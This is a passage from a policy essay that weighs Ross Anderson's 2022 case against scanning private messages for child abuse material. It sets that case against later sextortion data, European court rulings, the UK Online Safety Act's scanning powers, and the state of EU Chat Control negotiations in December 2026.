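Anderson concluded that the data did not support claims of a large and growing harm that starts online and that scanning images could prevent. Part of his evidence was that prosecutions for image offences had fallen since 2016, but this is weak evidence because prosecutions also depend on how many cases the police and courts can handle.

Sextortion has since become a large and growing harm that begins online. In 2022, Anderson described it as happening mostly between teenagers who knew each other, with about 5% of heterosexual teenagers reporting that they had been victims. NCMEC now describes offenders who use fake accounts to persuade teenage boys to send a nude picture and then immediately demand money. According to NCMEC (2026), it received more than 50,000 reports of this financial sextortion in 2025, up from about 36,000 in 2024, and it knows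 of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after being blackmailed this way. In Britain, sextortion reports to Report Remove in the first half of 2026 had already passed the total for 2025, and 95% involved boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

Part of the increase comes from better reporting. The National Crime Agency (2026) thinks it highly likely that publicity contributed to the British rise. NCMEC's broader category of online enticement grew much faster, to 1.4 million reports in 2025, but a 2024 American law had started requiring companies to report it. Still, publicity alone seems unlikely to explain the growth in financial sextortion. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) found that recent changes by the platforms had not stopped it.

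The last part of Anderson's claim holds up better, because the boy has only just taken the picture, so it isn't on any list of known images. Hash matching might catch a blackmailer who reuses someone else's known picture as bait, but otherwise it can help only after the victim has reported. A tool that recognises nudity on the boy's own phone could warn him before he sends anything, without having to report anyone. This is close to the warning system in Levy and Robinson's example. The IWF is now campaigning for nudity blockers on teenagers' phones.

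AI-generated images are a harder case for Anderson. The IWF reports in *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* that it found more of them in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Hash matching can't recognise a newly generated picture, so the IWF argues that companies need classifiers, which bring back the problem of false alarms. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. About 182,000 concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make such material, mostly by altering existing abuse images. The IWF warns against using its findings to measure how common abuse is worldwide.

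British arrests are no longer constant either. In Newswav's *Police arresting 1,000 paedophile suspects in UK every month*, Rob Jones of the NCA said that they had risen to 1,000 a month from 500–800 a few years earlier, and that leads from NCMEC had roughly doubled in three years. More arrests may reflect more offending, more detection or more police work. The NCA's count of referrals doesn't show which. The agency reports almost 100,000 for 2025 and calls that a fourfold increase in six years, which would mean about 25,000 in 2019. But Levy and Robinson's figures imply about 83,000 industry reports in 2020, so the two series probably measure different things.

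### When scanning stopped or shrank

Anderson used a more direct test from Germany, where police had access for only two years to stored records that helped them link internet addresses to suspects. A Max Planck Institute study compared this period with the years before and after, and Germany with other countries. By his account, it found that access did not deter crime, help solve more cases or lead to more convictions. This is a reason to be sceptical of police demands for data, but it may not apply to scanning, because scanning produces leads, whereas the stored records help identify a suspect after a lead has come in.

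In December 2020, EU privacy rules left companies unsure whether they could lawfully scan messages. NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks. The fall is good evidence that voluntary scanning had produced a large share of the reports, but it doesn't show that abuse increased or how many investigations were lost. The IWF is right that "a fall in reports does not mean a fall in abuse", but for the same reason, a rise in reports need not mean more abuse. To judge how much the lost reports mattered, one would need to count the arrests they would have led to and the children they would have helped protect.

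Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023. NCMEC's worldwide total then fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Encryption may explain the fall, but so may a way of bundling reports about viral material that NCMEC had introduced, as the campaign group Fight the New Drug noted. Anderson had conceded that British arrests might fall if Messenger adopted encryption, though he thought the evidence for this extremely weak. Arrests rose, and although they might have risen further without encryption, the 43% drop in worldwide reports clearly didn't bring a similar drop in British police work.

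The EU's legal basis for voluntary scanning lapsed again between April and July 2026. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern before the lapse. But Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had announced they would keep scanning, so those months are not evidence of what happens when the largest companies stop.

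## The argument in the UK and EU laws

Anderson thought it would be unlawful to make companies scan everyone's private messages, however well the software worked. Britain's Online Safety Bill and the EU's CSA Regulation, both still drafts in 2022, would have let authorities order such scanning. In *Chatcontrol or Child Protection?* (2022), a post on his research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, he presented his paper as a rebuttal of the intelligence agencies' argument, which he said had led to both drafts.

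### Rights and the "social contract"

Two European courts set limits on state surveillance. Brexit took Britain out of the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, but it remains subject to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may limit privacy only if the limit is necessary, proportionate and has a basis in law. Anderson wrote that the European courts had repeatedly struck down mass surveillance without warrant or suspicion.

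Anderson argued that scanning was neither necessary nor proportionate. Both tests depend on the goal, which he took to be reducing sexual violence against children. Most of that violence happens within families, and the strict law on indecent images that supports scanning also stops teachers and parents from helping a girl like Alice.

Anderson thought text scanning was harder to defend than image matching. With known images, he wrote, "there is at least the argument that a specific crime is being targeted". A grooming classifier has no such target, because it has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that involve grooming. He thought text search could work if an investigator kept refining a query until it returned few enough results to read. But agencies would do this in secret, with no outside audit, so reducing false alarms this way would make the legal problem worse.

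Anderson stated the case law too strongly. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court found Britain's earlier system of bulk interception unlawful, but it held that a state may intercept in bulk with strong safeguards, including independent authorisation from the start. The judgment concerned intelligence gathering, so it doesn't show that a court would accept a classifier on every phone, but it does mean that the lack of individual suspicion doesn't by itself make such scanning unlawful.

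A later case, *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), helps Anderson more. The same court ruled that Russia could not require the messaging service Telegram to decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats, because this would weaken encryption for all users. The judges did not consider client-side scanning, which leaves the encryption intact. To extend the ruling to such scanning, a court would have to accept the argument from "Bugs in our Pockets" that encryption can't keep a message private once software has searched it.

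Anderson also wrote that pervasive surveillance is contrary to human-rights law "just like torture". But he acknowledged earlier in the paper that the right to privacy, unlike the ban on torture, is not absolute. Supporters of scanning can therefore argue that it is proportionate, and evidence about how many children it protects is relevant to that argument.

Levy and Robinson appealed to a "social contract". They relied on a survey of 9,410 adults by ECPAT, an international network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. By Anderson's account, the survey found that people thought detecting child sexual abuse was at least as important as privacy. He called this use of the survey "disturbing". He replied that the social contract involves the whole of society and that an opinion poll can't waive anyone's human rights.

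Anderson was right about the law. The survey also shows less than it seems to, because people who say detection is "as important as" privacy haven't said which should give way when the two conflict, or how many false accusations they would accept.

Levy and Robinson's better argument was that scanning for abuse images partly benefits the phone's owner. It can keep unwanted abuse images away from users, warn a child who is about to send a picture, and limit the spread of a victim's images. They thought the remaining social risks deserved "democratic, informed debate". Their argument works well for warnings that stay on the phone, which Anderson thought might be lawful anyway, but less well for automatic reports to a moderator, which the owner can't refuse.

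### What Ofcom can order

The Online Safety Bill became law in October 2023 with the scanning power still in it. Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, send a company a "technology notice" if Ofcom considers the notice necessary and proportionate. According to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, a notice can require a company either to adopt accredited technology or to use its best endeavours to develop or find technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy.

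Ofcom officials explained in the *Technology Notices webinar transcript* that the power covers private as well as public communications for child abuse content. For terrorism, it covers only public content. Anderson had feared that scanning for radicalisation would spread to private messages, but the Act doesn't allow Ofcom to order that. However, the Act doesn't exempt end-to-end encrypted services from notices about child abuse.

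In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the government minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology had been accredited as accurate enough. Many people took this as a retreat, although the government said its position had not changed. The power to require scanning stayed in the Act, including the power to make a company try to develop suitable technology if none existed.

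Ofcom then spent more than two years on the accuracy standards for detecting terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. It opened a consultation in December 2024 and, according to its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026), published its statement on 8 May 2026. The government issued the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

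Ofcom's *Public technology accreditation feasibility study report* explains that once the standards are published, the regulator needs a scheme for accrediting particular products. Ofcom can't require anyone to use a product that hasn't been accredited.

No accuracy standard can fully resolve Anderson's objection, because precision also depends on how common grooming is on a given service. Ofcom would have to consider that when deciding whether a notice to a particular company was proportionate.

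Anderson welcomed one part of the bill, which let Ofcom require companies to be reachable when users complain, though he called the provisions "flabby". The Act also allows the heavy fines he had asked for, up to £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### How the EU proposal changed

The European Commission proposed the CSA Regulation in May 2022. Under a "detection order", a service would have had to search its users' content for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming, even if that content was end-to-end encrypted.

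The European Parliament adopted a narrower position in November 2023. It kept compulsory orders but wanted them aimed at suspects, approved by a judicial authority, limited in time and used only as a last resort. It also rejected the scanning of encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not agree on its position until 26 November 2025. It dropped compulsory scanning and proposed letting companies choose whether to scan.

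The resulting dispute is confusing because the compulsory option is less intrusive. Parliament wants to force companies to search a few people's messages, while the Council wants to let companies search everyone's.

| Position | Whose content | Who decides | What to look for | Encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | All users of a service under an order | An authority | Known images, new images and grooming | Included |
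| Parliament, 2026 | Individual suspects | A judge | Known images | Excluded |
| Council, November 2025 | All users of services that choose to scan | The company | Governments disagree | Excluded |

Some critics doubt that the Council's version would be voluntary in practice. The journalist Ken Macon argued that it would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scanned (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*).

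EU privacy rules forbid companies to monitor private messages, so even voluntary scanning needs a legal exception. A temporary one lapsed in April 2026. Shortly before, Parliament had voted by a majority of one against letting software assess unknown material, according to Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the law. The exception returned in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which runs until 3 April 2028. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre to get it through.

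The July law allows companies to scan messages voluntarily. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) gives the examples of Microsoft's Outlook, Google's Gmail and Meta's Instagram. The law expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. With it in place, failure to agree on the permanent law would not immediately end lawful scanning, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) points out.

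### The dispute in December 2026

By June 2026, negotiators for the Commission, Council and Parliament had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law too. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) concluded that this probably ruled out client-side scanning. The compulsory scanning of encrypted messages that Anderson had attacked in 2022 seemed to have been dropped.

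A leaked text has made that less certain. Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed dropping the explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to the German Bar Association. The association warned that companies might then be allowed to scan messages on users' devices before encryption (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). No company would have to do so, but one might plausibly choose to, since Apple's abandoned 2021 plan was also voluntary.

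The governments also disagree among themselves about what companies may look for. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, at least nine countries favoured "full scope", meaning known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted only known images. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. France also said that governments had already made a concession to Parliament by giving up the scanning of encrypted messages.

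Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Council fears a permanent law limited to searching individual users would detect less abuse material than voluntary scanning does now. The Commission added that legal uncertainty already keeps some companies from scanning widely across the EU. Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This example does little to support scanning private messages, because videos that outside organisations could find were probably public, and the negotiators have few disagreements about searching public content.

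Child-protection groups have pressed for the same thing. A coalition of children's rights advocates, quoted by the network Eurochild, called for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" without a quick agreement, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026). *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in July, Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance had asked for lasting rules that also balanced privacy.

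These groups and governments have found a real weakness in Parliament's position, which is that it gives up much of what scanning is for. A judge can approve a search only of someone already under suspicion, whereas hash matching sometimes leads the police to someone nobody suspected. Governments also doubt that targeted orders would add much, since the police can already ask companies for a suspect's data. Still, Parliament's approach largely meets Anderson's legal objection, and it would reduce false alarms because abuse should be more common among suspects than among all users.

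The Council's own legal service considers general scanning of private communications unlawful. Meister reported that it also objected to voluntary scanning of private messages, because that would still be a general search, but saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The Bar Association's president, Stefan von Raumer, argued that mass surveillance remains unlawful even when companies carry it out voluntarily. If the lawyers are right, even voluntary matching of known images alone, which looks like the most accurate compromise, is legally doubtful.

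Negotiators have sought a compromise. In September, they discussed "search plans", in which a company would apparently describe its detection technology and its safeguards against errors. A search could cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. The talks ended without a deal on private messages. According to Reuter, another idea being discussed would combine voluntary scanning with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft called that ridiculous, saying that doing both mass surveillance and targeted measures is not a compromise between them.

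The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to consider a new negotiating mandate. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, had expected them to approve one. The next negotiation with Parliament is due on 8 December. Reuter wrote on the day the ambassadors met that an agreement there was far from certain.

### How others used Anderson's paper

Computer Weekly reported on Anderson's paper in *Protecting children by scanning encrypted messages is ‘magical thinking’, says Cambridge professor*, and the encrypted messaging service Signal cited the paper. Anderson made the same case in a 2022 talk in Stockholm, which the research centre Digital Futures put online. In October 2022, he published a brief on the Online Safety Bill with Sam Gilbert and Diane Coyle through Cambridge's Bennett Institute. He refers to the brief in his paper where he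 calls for criminal sanctions or heavy fines against companies that ignore users' complaints.

In 2022 Anderson thanked Konstantin Macher, among others, for comments, and Macher was still campaigning against the EU law four years later. This shows that Anderson was in touch with the campaign, but not that he shaped it, since Macher may have had just as much influence on the paper.

None of this shows that Anderson changed either law. Before the British government's statement on technical feasibility, Signal had threatened to leave the UK and WhatsApp had refused to weaken its encryption. In the EU, the governments gave up compulsory scanning after years of opposition from many campaigners, companies and researchers, and some of the governments themselves. When the September talks ended without a deal on scanning, Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, credited Parliament's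 firmness and pressure from civil society.

Many others have also made Anderson's error-rate argument. Researchers have sent the EU open letters against the proposal since 2023, and 594 had signed the latest by 1 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They warn that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's information for review. The signatories could have reached this argument without him, because it follows from the arithmetic of any search for something rare.

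The letter's warning is a good argument against ordering companies to detect a large share of grooming. Like Anderson's, though, it poorly describes the scanning companies do now, because those that scan by choice keep their false alarms to a number they can review.

The signatories also go further than Anderson. They call perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", and warn that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent people. They support Parliament's view that only suspects identified by a judicial authority should have their messages analysed, which would end the voluntary matching of everyone's private pictures.

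Anderson's legal argument could also support ending the scanning of unencrypted messages, but he did not ask for that in 2022, and his practical proposals assumed that it would continue. He wrote that nobody should think about expanding server-side scanning until the authorities had an effective way of dealing with false positives. He also wanted prosecutors to let companies be slower to punish innocent users in "the scanning they already do".
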